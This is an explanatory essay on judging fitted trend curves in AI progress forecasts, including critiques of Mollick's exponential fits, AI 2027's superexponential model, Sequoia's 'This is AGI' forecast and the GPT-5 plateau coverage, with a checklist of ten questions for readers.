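The slope of a trend line depends on the start and end dates. The type of curve matters even more when someone extends the line past the last data point, as Sequoia Capital did with METR's chart, because two curves can fit all the past results equally well and still give very different forecasts.

### Exponential and logistic curves

An exponential curve grows by the same percentage in every equal period. Its formula is

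y = a × e^(kt),

where a is the value at time zero and k sets the growth rate. A logistic curve starts in almost the same way but then slows and approaches a ceiling:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

L is the ceiling and m is the midpoint, the time at which the curve reaches half of L.

Long before the midpoint, e^(−k(t − m)) is so large that adding 1 hardly changes it, so the formula is almost exactly L × e^(k(t − m)), which is an exponential. The logistic curve lies below that exponential by a fraction y/L of the exponential's value. When a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is at 5%, the exponential is at 5.3%, and no ordinary benchmark can measure a difference of 0.3 points.

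Suppose the best scores on a new benchmark, measured every six months, are 3%, 5%, 8%, 13% and 20%. The table shows three curves that fit these results.

| Month | Measured | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| 18 | 13 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| 24 | 20 | 20.3 | 20.2 | 20.1 |
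| 36 | – | 52 | 42 | 34 |
| 48 | – | 133 | 67 | 44 |

All three curves pass within about half a point of every measured score. On a test with 200 questions, a score of 20% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so these results can't show which curve is right. Two years after the last result, the forecasts are 133%, 67% and 44%. The first is impossible for a test score, but 133 would be an ordinary forecast for hours or dollars. The third would be right if half the questions had faulty answer keys. The scores start to show where the ceiling is only when growth has clearly slowed, and by then forecasting the slowdown is much less useful.

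### Four exponentials fitted to percentages

Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, argued in *The Shape of the Thing* (2026) that AI is improving exponentially. He showed METR's chart and four more, each with an exponential curve fitted to percentage scores. The newsletter Splained replied with *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, which goes through the four charts one by one.

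| Benchmark | Data points | When the fitted curve reaches 100% | Splained's main objection to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Many | End of 2025 | The curve is above all of the latest eight models |
| GDPval | 5 | About 21 April 2026 | Almost any accelerating curve would fit so few points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9 | Early 2027 | The curve is too high at both ends and too low in the middle |
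| Pencil Puzzle Bench | 7 | April 2026 | Scores barely moved for years and then jumped |

The 100% ceiling is a problem for all four charts. On the GPQA chart, the dashed curve reaches 100% and abruptly goes flat, which an exponential can't do. The scores on that chart run from about 12% to 94%, most of the possible range, and Splained judged by eye that even a straight line would fit them better.

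The GDPval curve fits its five points closely. It doubles every 237 days and gives 87% for 5 March, when GPT-5.4 actually scored 83%. Splained calculated that by summer the curve would show AI beating human experts 110% of the time, which is impossible. The latest gain on the chart, 12 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, was the smallest, which fits a logistic curve better than an exponential one.

No model had reached 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, so the ceiling was not yet a practical problem. Splained based its objection on the pattern in how the fitted curve missed the data, and acknowledged that nine data points are too few for a firm diagnosis.

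On Mollick's chart of Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles, four models scored under 10%, and then Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 jumped far ahead within about a month. The fitted curve seems to leave out the oldest model, perhaps because it scored zero and an exponential curve can't pass through zero. The jump coincided with higher spending. GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per puzzle attempt and GPT-5.2 cost $5.07, compared with $0.28 for GPT-5.1 at a lower reasoning setting.

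Mollick had already conceded part of this in a post on X about "exponential improvements", where he added that "technically" he meant logistic improvement. Splained calls this a major concession, because exponential growth keeps accelerating while logistic growth levels off, and objects that the essay leaves it out.

### A test's ceiling is not a limit on ability

Splained is right that exponentials are the wrong curves for these scores. It also concludes that the four charts are evidence against continuing exponential improvement in AI, but they can't show that either. Each ceiling is a limit of the test, so scores flatten near it however fast AI is improving.

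Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, benchmark scores follow a logistic curve exactly if capability rises at a constant rate from model to model, and they level off even if capability growth speeds up. For example, if a benchmark has a slope of 3 and four yearly models have capabilities 0.5 below its difficulty, equal to it, 0.5 above it and 1.5 above it, the models score 18%, 50%, 82% and 99%. The last increase in capability is twice as big as the others but produces the smallest gain in points.

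Scores published since March 2026 count against both readings. By July, according to Wiblin, graders rated Claude Fable 5's work as good as or better than the human's in more than 95% of GDPval comparisons. Mollick's curve, extended to the same date, gives 124%, so the logistic shape predicted the score better.

But AI wasn't levelling off. In log-odds, which allow for the ceiling, GDPval scores rose by 0.7 in the three months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and by at least 1.4 in the following four months. The switch from human to AI graders could explain part of the second gain, as could a difference in how the two figures treat ties. The composite index is better evidence, and Wiblin reports that in mid-2026 it was still rising two to three times as fast as before September 2024.

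A top score on a test doesn't mean AI has mastered the work the test is meant to represent. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval while AI's effects on the economy remained muted.

In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, published in October, Mollick (2026) again described AI progress as exponential but used more suitable measures. For GPQA, he charts the cost of a correct answer, which fell 750-fold, from 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent. He also reports that the length of task AI could do doubled eight times, from four minutes to 17 hours. An exponential is at least possible for both measures, because costs can keep halving and task lengths can keep doubling. However, METR considered its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, and Mollick's suggestion that the figure might now be 17 weeks comes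 from other studies.

### School ages on a compute trend

Forecasters rely more on fitted curves than Mollick did, because their conclusions lie beyond the data. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner plotted the "effective compute" used to train AI models, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms. It rose in a roughly straight line on a log scale. Labels beside the chart compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Aschenbrenner extended the line to an automated AI researcher around 2027.

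Researchers can estimate effective compute, but the chart's conclusion depends on the school-age labels, which are Aschenbrenner's judgement of what each model felt like to use. It also depends on the assumptions that another equal stretch of the compute axis will bring another equal step in ability, and that this step leads from a good student to a professional researcher.

The same line would look disappointing with a different label. In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord says that halving a model's error at predicting text has taken about a million times more compute. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. At Ord's rate, a 70-fold increase removes only 19% of the error. So one step on the chart could be labeled either "elementary school to high school" or "19% less error". Ord says both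 steps felt like big improvements and that the error measure may not be what matters, and he doesn't claim that the second label is the true one.

Ord's main objection is that the line had already bent when Aschenbrenner published the essay. In late 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI was disappointed with its next model, later released as GPT-4.5, which had used ten times GPT-4's compute. According to Ord, AI companies answer that some kind of scaling has to continue, but it doesn't have to be pre-training. He thinks that makes sense but doubts that new kinds of scaling will bring the same benefits.

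Aschenbrenner's essay had allowed for this by counting gains from turning chatbots into agents separately from the compute line. Since then, reasoning models have sped up general progress, and pre-training has recovered too. OpenAI's loss figures show a steep improvement in 2026, and Wiblin's preferred explanation for the jump at Claude Mythos Preview was that the model was much bigger. The forecast of an automated researcher around 2027 is therefore still plausible, but the evidence for it now comes from direct measurements of what AI can do, which the chart didn't include.

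### A curve that reaches infinity

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. According to a later note on the website, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. The team, now called the AI Futures Project, supported the story with a model of when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do everything their best engineers do, only much faster and more cheaply.

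One version of the model extends METR's 80% time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. It gave 45% of its weight to a curve that grows faster than an exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, n doublings take

T(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = T(1 − r^n)/(1 − r).

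The model started from 15 minutes, with T at 4.5 months and r at 0.9, so n doublings take 45(1 − 0.9^n) months.

| Doublings | 80% time horizon | Months at a constant doubling time | Months if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 262,000 hours (131 working years) | 90 | 39.5 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 |

The two curves reach an eight-hour horizon only four months apart, but the faster one reaches infinity after 45 months. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a blog post by titotal (2025), showed that this date doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

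titotal, a computational physicist, also fitted the same curve to METR's data with adjustable values and compared it with another three-value curve. Both matched the past almost equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. In a final chart, titotal drew six curves that could each be defended by ignoring some of the data, with dates for a superhuman coder that ranged from mid-2026 to never.

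The team's other method, which it preferred, began by fitting a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, to estimate when AI would score 1.5, roughly the best human level. The problem was the curve's ceiling, which the forecasters assumed to be 2.0. They reported that values from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference, but with a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. When titotal let a computer choose the ceiling, the result was barely above the existing scores. The simulations used each forecaster's adjusted estimate rather than the fitted result itself.

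The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It agreed that many different lines fit the data, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and admitted a bug in how the model sped up research. Fixing that bug alone delayed the median date by nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, moved the median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

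The team answered the nanosecond objection well. If doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should start with slower doublings, which would shift the whole curve to a later date. The team also defended the faster-than-exponential shape, which it said deserved more than 45% of the weight. It argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

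That argument supports faster growth at some point, but it doesn't show that such growth had begun in 2025 or that 10% is the right figure. One of the forecasters tried to estimate how hard each doubling would be without first checking what the answers implied for the curve. The estimates suggested that the speed-up would become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months, so the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons. In August 2026, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed the dispute over the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons and switched to a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

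titotal's other complaint was about the chart that the public saw. Its curve didn't come from the model, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. The team later found that it had also drawn the curve wrongly. The caption said that each doubling of the time horizon got 15% easier, but the code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That defence doesn't cover a published curve that differs from its own description.

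The error changes how accurate the forecast appears. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that 80% time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the public chart. Someone could therefore call the forecast accurate or about 50% too fast, depending on which curve they chose to grade. Across all of *AI 2027*'s numerical predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

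### The November 2026 update

The team's forecasts have since moved back towards the original story. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

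The team's main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The team converts this into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. This is good evidence that AI is speeding up research sooner than the team expected, but it also shows that the model was badly wrong about the quantity it is now used to project.

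The forecast date still depends heavily on the curve. If the recent pace continues, AI that can replace human researchers arrives in July or September 2027, depending on how the team handles uncertainty. An exponential fitted to employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match the new estimate, gives February 2027.

METR's chart of Anthropic's models can also be read in more than one way. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it without trend lines, with public models only and with several other fits. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data quite well. Under that fit, progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR estimated.

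The time horizons implied by *AI 2027* were more than 110 times longer than Naam's rough estimates from ordinary work at OpenAI and Google. Naam was estimating what AI can do reliably, while METR was estimating the pace of improvement. The gap is a strong reason not to read the *AI 2027* curve as the length of real tasks that a company can hand over to AI.

### Checks on a fitted curve

Readers can start by comparing the number of data points with the number of adjustable values in the curve. An exponential has two adjustable values, so it can fit any two positive points exactly, and the GDPval fit had only three points beyond those two to test it. titotal counted 11 points in METR's original data and at least six adjustable values in the full *AI 2027* curve. Forecasters can set some of those values by judgement, but the forecast then depends mostly on that judgement and little on the data.

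The next check is for runs of points on one side of the curve. If each point were equally likely to fall above or below it, the chance that the latest eight GPQA points would all fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)^8, or one in 128, which makes the GPQA fit look poor. The Humanity's Last Exam pattern, with the curve too high, then too low, then too high again, is much weaker evidence of a poor fit, because nine random points would form three or fewer runs about one time in seven. Both probabilities are rough, because scores for models from the same company often fall on the same side of the curve.

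A forecast also needs an error band. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, a forecast that starts from the bottom of the interval reaches any target more than 14 months later than one that starts from the top. The interval covers only measurement error, so readers also need at least one other curve that fits the same points to see the uncertainty about the curve's shape.

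The best way to test an extrapolation is to check an old forecast whose date has passed. In March 2025 METR reported that the length of tasks AI models could complete with 50% success was doubling every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate was 59 minutes, so the trend implied 3.2 hours a year later. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was above the forecast. At 80% success the forecast was closer, at 49 minutes against an estimate of 70.

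Other forecasts from that period mostly erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Todd's own "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026 were also too low. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and the advances they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

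## The questions in order, applied to an optimistic and a sceptical argument

Ten questions are enough to check most arguments about AI progress, including arguments that describe a chart without showing it.

1. What is the claim, and do the data cover it? Be suspicious if the data are about test tasks in software and the conclusion is about work in general. Rewrite the claim as one sentence with a quantity and two dates, and see whether the data support that sentence.
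2. What does the number measure? "Can", "reliably" and "human-level" are bad signs if no success rate comes with them. The benchmark's own page should have the definition.
3. Why these benchmarks? Watch for top scores above about 90%, and for a test that has disappeared since the company's last announcement. A composite index gives a quick second opinion.
4. Did all the systems take the same test? Footnotes about extra attempts, tools or omitted questions suggest that they didn't. Look for an outside group that ran all the models itself.
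5. Who are the humans? A line marked "human" with no description of the people is a warning. Find out who they were, how long they had and who graded the work.
6. How big is the gap in numbers? If the axis starts above zero, ignore the picture, subtract one score from the other and compare the failure rates.
7. What did the result cost? A single dot, or a cost axis without numbers, hides the answer. Compare the models at the same price.
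8. Why does the period start and end there? Look for a jump just inside or just outside it. Move each end by one model and recalculate the growth per month.
9. How far does the argument go past the data? An exact date for something nobody has measured is the usual sign. Redo the sum with another published growth rate.
10. Who benefits, and what did they leave out? An argument that mentions no contrary result probably omits one. Search for the strongest and see whether it changes the conclusion.

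The question about the author's interests comes last because those interests are a reason to ask the other questions but don't show that any of the answers are wrong.

### Sequoia's "This is AGI"

Pat Grady, who co-leads Sequoia Capital, and Sonya Huang, a partner there, published *2026: This is AGI* on 14 January 2026, according to *AGI Is Here in 2026* (Bruce, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Grady and Huang define it as "the ability to figure things out" and write that AI agents able to work on long tasks already have it.

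Sequoia Capital sets out its forecast in a few lines. It writes that agents can "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes" and cites METR's finding that the length of task they can handle doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it expects agents to complete tasks that take human experts a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

Grady and Huang don't show their calculations, so readers have to guess how many hours they count in a year. The table is based on an assumed year of 250 eight-hour working days and starts from 30 minutes in mid-January 2026.

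| Length of task | Working hours | Doublings needed | Sequoia's date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 8 | 4.0 | 2028 | May 2028 | May 2027 |
| A year | 2,000 | 12.0 | 2034 | January 2033 | January 2030 |
| A century | 200,000 | 18.6 | 2037 | November 2036 | March 2032 |

Counting all 24 hours of the day instead gives April 2029, April 2034 and February 2038. Neither method matches all three of Sequoia's dates exactly, but neither is ever off by much more than a year. The doubling time matters far more, since using four months instead of seven makes the date for century-long tasks almost five years earlier.

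The seven-month doubling time was the slower choice, since METR's data already showed faster growth in 2024 and 2025. On the day the essay came out, Cotra published a forecast that started from the same long-run trend, which implied a 50% time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was the true one, and by early March thought even 24 hours was much too conservative. Investors who wanted the most exciting curve could have picked a steeper one, so the choice of period is not the flaw in this argument.

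Grady and Huang say "reliably" but give no success rate. Their 30 minutes is close to METR's 80% horizons at the time, which were 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If they meant 50%, they should have started from nearly five hours, and the same trend would reach a day's work in June 2026. If they meant 95%, METR's curve for Opus 4.5 implies a starting point of about two minutes, and the trend would reach a day's work in September 2030. The 95% figure is rough, but if "reliably" means 19 times out of 20, each of Sequoia's dates should be more than two years later.

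The essay also uses "30 minutes" in two senses. METR counts the time a human would need, but Grady and Huang's main example, an agent that finds a candidate for a recruiting job in 31 minutes, counts the agent's time. The example is weak evidence in any case, because the founder is unnamed and the story ends when the agent has drafted an email to one person, before anyone knows whether that person is interested. The agent picked that person partly because they had been posting less on social media, which it took as a sign of unhappiness at work.

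A century of work is even harder to define. One of the essay's examples is "200,000 clinical trials no one's cross-referenced". At an hour per trial, a person would need the 200,000 hours in the table. But under METR's rule for work that splits into separate pieces, most of the project is a one-hour task repeated 200,000 times, which agents could do without any growth in their time horizon. Another example, rewriting the whole US tax code to make it coherent, is closer to a single long task because a change in one part affects the others, but nobody has timed a person doing it.

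Grady and Huang disclose that they are investors and disclaim any authority to define AGI technically. They also say that agents still hallucinate, lose context and sometimes go in the wrong direction. They tell founders to build agents now, which is useful to a firm that wants to fund those founders. They name eight young companies whose agents customers can "hire", in fields from law to chip design, but don't say whether Sequoia owns shares in any of them. They thank ten people for reviewing drafts, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*, both joined a trip with a co-founder of the AI chip company Etched while Sequoia was trying to invest in it.

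### How the Sequoia forecast has done

The forecast was too cautious on METR's tests. If the 80% horizon had started at 30 minutes and doubled every seven months, agents would have reached 3 hours 6 minutes in July 2027. Claude Mythos Preview had that horizon in April 2026. METR's change of task suite explains part of the difference, because GPT-5.2 had an 80% horizon of 55 minutes on the new tasks. But even starting from 55 minutes, the trend doesn't reach Mythos's figure until January 2027.

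According to Faisal, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete was doubling every 3.6 months by November. If the working week in Faisal's headline is the length of task that agents complete 50% of the time, the length they complete 80% of the time is probably between four and eight hours. Agents may therefore be close to doing the day's work that Sequoia expected in 2028.

Grady and Huang were also right that 2026 would be the year of agents. They wrote that coding agents had crossed a threshold "in the last few weeks", and Wiblin later dated the change to the same weeks. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, but in December he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Tens of thousands of other programmers came to a similar view that month.

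The evidence for "AGI is here, now" is much weaker. Naam's rough 80% horizons for ordinary work at Google and OpenAI are both below the 30 minutes that Sequoia started from ten months earlier. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's chart would predict.

Grady instead attributes the gap between what models can do and what companies get from them to slow adoption. At an April event described in Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), he advised founders to exploit the "diffusion gap" between the models' capabilities and what the largest American companies had put to use. Slow adoption must explain some of the gap, but it can't explain much of it inside OpenAI and Google, where staff have early access to the models and strong reasons to use them.

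### GPT-5 as a plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and within about two weeks New Scientist, The New Yorker and the Financial Times had published articles suggesting that AI progress might be slowing. The coverage was not entirely independent, since Joe Wilkins's Futurism article, *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, relied on what Gary Marcus had told The New Yorker. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, has criticised large language models for years.

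Some of the coverage was selective in ways that checking the charts would not reveal. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, as saying it made sense for people to think more about applications of AI and less about AGI. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that the newspaper cut the next part of the quotation, in which Brundage said the technology was "still proceeding very rapidly". The newspaper changed the article after he complained.

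Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for The New Yorker, made the most careful version of the argument in *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were great leaps because OpenAI made its models much bigger and trained them on much more text. When that stopped working so well, he said, companies turned to improving models after this first stage of training, and the gains became narrower. He compared the newer methods to souping up a Toyota Camry, which can make it more useful but will never turn it into a Ferrari.

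Newport's title is a question, and much of the essay is conditional. The line under the title is less cautious and describes GPT-5 as the latest product to suggest that progress "has stalled". In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a post on his own blog, Newport told readers it was "safe, at least for now" to turn their attention away from technology leaders' claims.

The sceptical argument is weakest in its choice of starting point. Newport judges GPT-4 against everything that came before it, but most of the complaints he reports about GPT-5 compare it with models only months old. Marcus does the same in *GPT-5*, a newsletter post from two days after the launch. He wrote that people saw GPT-4 as a radical advance over GPT-3, while GPT-5 was "barely better than last month's flavor of the month (Grok 4)". Obsolete objected to this mismatch at the time, and METR's original time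 horizons show how much the starting point matters. Epoch AI calculated the growth in the first two rows of the table, and the third uses METR's figures of 94 minutes for o3 and 138 for GPT-5.

| Comparison | Months between releases | Growth in 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 36-fold | 6.6 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 25-fold | 6.2 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | under 4 | 1.5-fold | 6.7 months |

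The pace is nearly the same in all three rows. Obsolete argued that the smaller total gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 suggested a relative slowdown, but the shorter gap between those releases accounts for the difference. On METR's larger suite, released five months later, the second row becomes a 61-fold gain with a doubling time of 4.9 months.

People still had a reason to be less impressed. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, while the median leader since then has lasted about seven weeks. When the lead changes that often, each new leader is only a small improvement on the last, even if overall progress is just as fast.

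### GPT-5 against the trend

GPT-5 was also on trend on the composite index. It scored 150.00, and Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models gives 150.07 for its release date. This is a weak test, because Epoch fitted the line a year later and included GPT-5 in the data. A straight line fitted to only the five record-setting reasoning models before GPT-5 gives 150.5, which puts GPT-5 half a point below the trend, or about two weeks of progress.

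Newport gives no benchmark scores, so he didn't rely on nearly saturated tests, and he accepts that GPT-5 was better at programming. New Scientist did rely on such tests when it reported that GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was smaller on many benchmarks than GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the reporter named MMLU and HumanEval, an old programming test. On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%, so the second gain is much smaller in points. But the second gain is larger when measured by the proportional drop in failures, because GPT-4 failed a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed a fifth as many as GPT-4.

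Some replies to the sceptics rely on selected benchmarks too. Epoch AI also compared the two jumps on benchmarks that people talked about at the time, favouring ones on which the earlier model had struggled. Large gains are almost certain on tests chosen that way. Epoch called its approach naive and the comparison subjective. Obsolete's best example, SWE-bench Verified, has the same problem, because GPT-4 Turbo scored only 2.8% on it. These results show that GPT-5 could do things GPT-4 couldn't, but they are poor evidence about whether progress was slowing. The time horizons and the composite index are better evidence, since nobody chose them for this comparison.

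Marcus picked his benchmark too. He correctly noted that GPT-5 scored below Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford looked at more tests and found GPT-5 level with its rivals on GPQA, behind Grok 4 on both versions of ARC-AGI, and slightly ahead on a test of research skills. Its gain on FrontierMath was in line with the trend. So OpenAI had no clear lead, as Marcus said. But if a rival had reached the same level a month earlier, that would be bad news for OpenAI without being evidence that AI progress was slowing.

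Whether GPT-5 was "on trend" also depends on which trend it is compared with. tdko, a commenter on LessWrong, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the curve published with *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of the year. tdko doubted that any model would reach four hours by then, and none did. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt moved his forecasts later because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. GPT-5 was a fair reason to doubt the most aggressive forecasts, and Newport could have made that argument without suggesting a plateau.

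### What survived of the plateau argument

Newport was right that progress slowed for a while after GPT-4. The best score on Epoch AI's index was 126.2 in March 2023 and 126.5 in February 2024. But the slow period was over by the time he wrote. Epoch later dated an acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, more than a year before GPT-5.

Newport's point that the gains had become narrower has held up fairly well. Models still struggled with judgement in METR's November 2026 update, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newport also expected AI to change programming dramatically even if the rest of his moderate forecast came true, and it has.

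The main suggestion, that AI might not get much better, soon turned out to be wrong. By June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch's index, the best score had risen 12.5 points in ten months, more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Much of that gain probably came from the methods Newport had likened to merely souping up a car. Wiblin knows of no better explanation for the agents of December 2025 than more scaling and more reinforcement learning.

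The economic forecasts also did badly. Newport asked Marcus and two other sceptics about the coming years, but did not ask anyone who expected rapid progress. Ed Zitron, a technology analyst, told him that generative AI was a $50 billion market, and Marcus said $50 billion or perhaps $100 billion. By July 2026, Wiblin put the industry's revenue at over $50 billion a year and thought OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for an annual rate above $200 billion by December.

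Zitron's worry about spending has held up better. He had counted $560 billion of AI investment by the largest technology companies over 18 months, against about $35 billion of revenue. Wiblin estimates the industry's investment in 2026 at about $600 billion, and thinks the new data centres will have to earn roughly that much every year to pay off.

Marcus made one easily checked forecast, that GPT-5 was unlikely to stay ahead for more than a couple of months. On Epoch's index, the lead lasted 15 weeks, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI in November. His larger conclusion, that language models had hit a wall because they can't generalise, doesn't fit what happened over the following year.

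### Which questions mattered most

For Sequoia, the most useful question was what the number measures. The same data and doubling time give 2026, 2028 or 2030 as the year AI can do a day's work, depending on the success rate required. For Newport and Marcus, the most useful question was what period the comparison covers, because GPT-5 was either 1.5 times or 25 times better than its predecessor, depending on which earlier model counts as the predecessor. Both arguments claim more than their evidence covers. Sequoia draws conclusions about general intelligence from software tasks, and Newport doubts AI as a whole because of trouble with one way of improving language models.

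The question about interests did less than a suspicious reader might expect. Sequoia stood to gain from excitement about AI, yet its dates were too late by METR's measure. Newport had no comparable financial stake, and his main suggestion was further from what happened. Marcus had a reputation to defend and a rival approach to promote, and was right about OpenAI's lead but wrong about the wall. The vertical axis didn't matter at all, since neither Sequoia's forecast nor Newport's essay depends on a drawn chart. (The badly drawn bars at the GPT-5 launch embarrassed OpenAI but have no bearing on whether progress had stalled.)

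Some questions had no public answer. Sequoia hasn't said what success rate it meant. Neither argument covers what the results cost, so a reader can't tell from them whether longer tasks also cost more. Newport's explanation of why progress slowed depends on how OpenAI built GPT-5. OpenAI didn't say at the launch whether the model used new algorithms or new data, as the University of Edinburgh noted in an article asking whether AI had plateaued.

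The hardest claim to check is Marcus's remark to Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024. Usefulness to companies is a better test of progress than any benchmark in either argument, but neither argument had data on it. The later growth in revenue shows that customers found the models of 2026 worth paying for, but not whether Marcus was wrong about the ones they had in August 2025.

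## Presenting a progress chart so that others can check it

Readers can't answer some of the ten questions without help from the chart's maker. Sequoia, for example, never gave the success rate. Anyone about to publish a progress chart can answer most of the ten questions in advance with a short note and a data file.

### What to publish with the chart

- The number of benchmarks run, all the results, and the reason for leaving any of them off the chart.
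- The settings for each model: exact version, prompts, tools, number of attempts, limit on answer length, and who ran the test.
- The cost per task.
- An interval around each score, and what kind of interval it is.
- The date of each result, and the reason for the start and end dates.
- The result on each question, and the code that draws the chart.
- A second version with another reasonable scale or period.
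- Who paid for the work, and who could stop its publication.

If readers know how many benchmarks a company ran, they can estimate how much publishing only the best result exaggerates the gain. Choosing the benchmarks before seeing any results avoids the problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 635 benchmarks, and the field for a link to a plan registered in advance was empty for all of them.

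Test settings can change a score by more than the difference between two models. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to The Decoder. Companies also change settings between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers when it tested o1 on AIME, used only eight for o3, and by GPT-5 seems to have dropped this method and added tools. A line through those three scores would mix progress with changes in the test. The same post criticizes Anthropic for switching between averaging five and ten attempts on GPQA, but this matters much less because averaging more attempts makes a score steadier without raising it on average.

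Different settings for different models are sometimes fairer than identical ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends scoring every model the same way but lets prompts differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do. Evaluators who adjust a test as they go should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

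### Error bars that readers won't misread

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

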